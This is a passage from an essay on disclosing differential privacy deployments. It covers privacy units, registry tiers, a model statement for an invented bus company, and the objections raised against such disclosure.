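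The registry's guide distinguishes person-level, user-level and event-level privacy, using taxi trips as an example. If someone opens a new account for every trip, a user-level guarantee may give that person little more protection than an event-level one. The guide's distinction therefore allows for accounts that don't match people, but an entry is useful only if the publisher also states how often this happens.

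Entries in OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* have one of three levels of detail. OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers* requires the privacy unit from the second tier upwards, so a first-tier entry can name the publisher, the data and their intended use but omit what the guarantee protects. A publisher could reach the highest tier with an ε of 100 because, as the registry warns, the tiers reflect how much information an entry contains, not the quality of the deployment.

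NIST plans to host a permanent version and have a public working group check contributions. NIST (2025) accepted comments on a draft plan until 5 December 2025. OpenDP's *References and resources* reported in March 2026 that a revision was under way. A timeline by Howarth, who leads the work at NIST, gave an approximate launch date of August 2026.

Thirty entries can show the range of current practice but not what is typical, because organisations that say little about their methods are the least likely to appear. *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders have limited knowledge of how private companies use DP. It warns that companies could use DP to "privacy wash" their systems, gaining a good reputation without giving people meaningful protection.

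### What a statement should contain

A useful statement would combine the experts' list with the details they left out:

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | They cannot interpret ε without it. |
| Adjacency rule | An ε of 1 under add-or-remove can mean 2 under replace-one. |
| Attribution rule | An email about Bob's surgery may count only as Alice's. |
| Identifier and its known failures | Someone with two accounts can have twice the stated ε. |
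| Cap and share of records dropped | The figures may understate what the most active users do. |
| Renewal period | An ε of 1 a day can add up to 365 a year. |
| ε and δ for more than one unit | A strong guarantee for a record can be a weak one for a person or an employer. |
| Audit results, with the unit tested | An attack may expose a problem that a weak guarantee allows. |

Cummings, Hod and colleagues suggest that an organisation should also explain which threats it wants DP to prevent and whether these match the concerns of the people in the data. A list of harms that the guarantee does not cover would also help.

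Here is a model statement for an invented release by a bus company whose travel cards do not always correspond to people:

> These figures show how many bus trips ended at each of our 300 stops in March, with random noise added to protect the trips on each travel card. The privacy unit is all the trips on one card in one month, so neighbouring datasets differ by the presence or absence of one card's trips. Each trip belongs to the card that paid for it, even if the cardholder was paying for someone else. Phones and plastic cards have different numbers, so we treat a passenger who uses both as two. In a separate survey of 500 passengers, 12% had used more than one card in the past month. Some families share a card. We counted at most 20 trips per card, chosen at random, which left out about 15% of all trips, so the figures understate travel by frequent passengers. The noise in each figure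 has a standard deviation of about 35 trips. We publish new figures every month, and the guarantee covers each month separately. δ is zero. For one trip, ε is at most 0.08. For one month, it is at most 1 for one card, 1.8 for one of several people who share a card, 2 for a person with two cards, and 50 for an employer with 50 staff who use one card each. Over a year, it is at most 12 for a person with one card. We tested our software on invented trips, running it 10,000 times with a particular card in the data and 10,000 times without it. Our best attack showed that ε was at least 0.75 for one card, and at least 1.5 when we repeated the test with two cards.

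The counts use 0.8 of the monthly ε of 1, because one card can change them by at most 20 in total and each has Laplace noise with scale 25 (20/25 = 0.8). The company uses the other 0.2 to estimate the number of trips it left out, because that number also comes from private data. For this estimate, it counts at most 100 omitted trips per card and adds noise with scale 500.

The limit for someone who shares a card is higher than 1 because another person's trips can fill the places under the cap, as with Ana and Ben's shared account. The counts could then change by 40 in total, giving an ε of 1.6 for the counts and 1.8 overall.

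The survey of passengers may be the most useful part of the statement. It suggests that between about 9% and 15% of passengers use more than one card, which shows readers that the one-card guarantee does not apply to everyone. The company could strengthen the guarantee by halving ε for each card. Passengers with two cards would then have an ε of at most 1, but the noise would double.

### Objections to disclosure

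Such a statement might confuse people with no technical background. Dibia and colleagues summarise several user studies that support this concern. A 2021 study found that written descriptions did not explain DP guarantees effectively to the public. A 2022 study found that describing risks in numbers can improve understanding, but that people with weak numeracy often still struggle. Metaphors such as a blurred image helped people understand DP but sometimes misled them. Illustrations and animations worked better in one study.

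These studies mostly tested explanations of DP in general or of ε, so they leave open how well people understand privacy units. Ten of the 12 experts preferred a label with two layers, a short summary for everyone and a second layer with technical details. Two others wanted a third layer for readers such as demographers, who understand statistics but not DP. The bus company's summary could say:

> Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that you took one of our buses in March. These figures could make that person at most 73% sure if you used one card, or 88% sure if you used two.

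Omitting the unit would make the summary more misleading, because people who read only that DP protects their data may assume that it covers everything about them. Someone also needs to check what publishers write, since Dibia and colleagues cite research showing that Apple's privacy labels for apps are hard to find and sometimes inaccurate.

Specialists can misuse the numbers as well. One expert warned that people would compare values of ε because numbers are easy to compare, and might reach the wrong conclusions. Altman and colleagues say that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks. In an example from Khavkin and Toch, Israel's Ministry of Health aimed for a total ε below 10 in a release of birth records, partly because of earlier releases on Desfontaines's list. The ministry's unit was a single birth, while many entries on that list protect one user's data from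 a single day or month.

A larger registry could make high values of ε seem normal, though Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will instead motivate organisations to strengthen their protections. There is little evidence either way, but showing the unit beside every ε and letting readers filter by unit would at least discourage the most misleading comparisons. Cummings and Sarathy likewise call for communicating all the parameters and choices in a deployment, and for ways to help people understand technical disclosures.

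Publishing the algorithm and noise level does not weaken the DP guarantee, because the definition already allows for an attacker who knows both, along with every other record. Only the raw data and the actual random draws must stay secret. Cummings and Sarathy count outside scrutiny of the algorithm among DP's advantages.

Some items in a statement can reveal private information if the publisher calculates them exactly from the protected data, such as the share of records dropped, the size of the largest contributor and the number of people with two accounts. The publisher can add noise to these figures and include the resulting privacy loss in ε, as the bus company did, or take the figures from a separate source. An audit report should describe leaks of invented records and never reproduce a real person's details. If an audit finds a serious leak before publication, the publisher should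 fix it or withhold the data, because a warning in the documentation would not protect anyone.

Disclosure might also discourage organisations from publishing data or from using DP at all. The practitioners Nanayakkara and colleagues interviewed were enthusiastic about the registry but mentioned the work involved and the risk of making their choices public. A company that admits its guarantee covers only a device may look worse than a competitor that promises "user-level" privacy without explaining what that means. People may also be reluctant to contribute data. One expert told Dibia and colleagues that members of rare groups might not answer a survey if they learned that the results would be too noisy to represent them.

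A team cannot calculate the noise without choosing a unit, an adjacency rule and a cap, so writing these down takes little extra work. Estimating how many people have two accounts or running a strong audit takes much longer. A small publisher could reasonably state that it has done neither, which still gives readers more information than saying nothing. The registry's first tier makes participation easier, but it would be better if it also required the unit, which takes one sentence to state.

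The reputational risk is harder to remove while disclosure is voluntary. Altman and colleagues hope that a prominent registry will establish a norm of openness. Cummings and Sarathy suggest competitive pressure, though they describe work on governing DP systems as in its "very early stages". Funders, regulators and large customers could speed up the shift to openness by rejecting any DP claim that does not name its unit.
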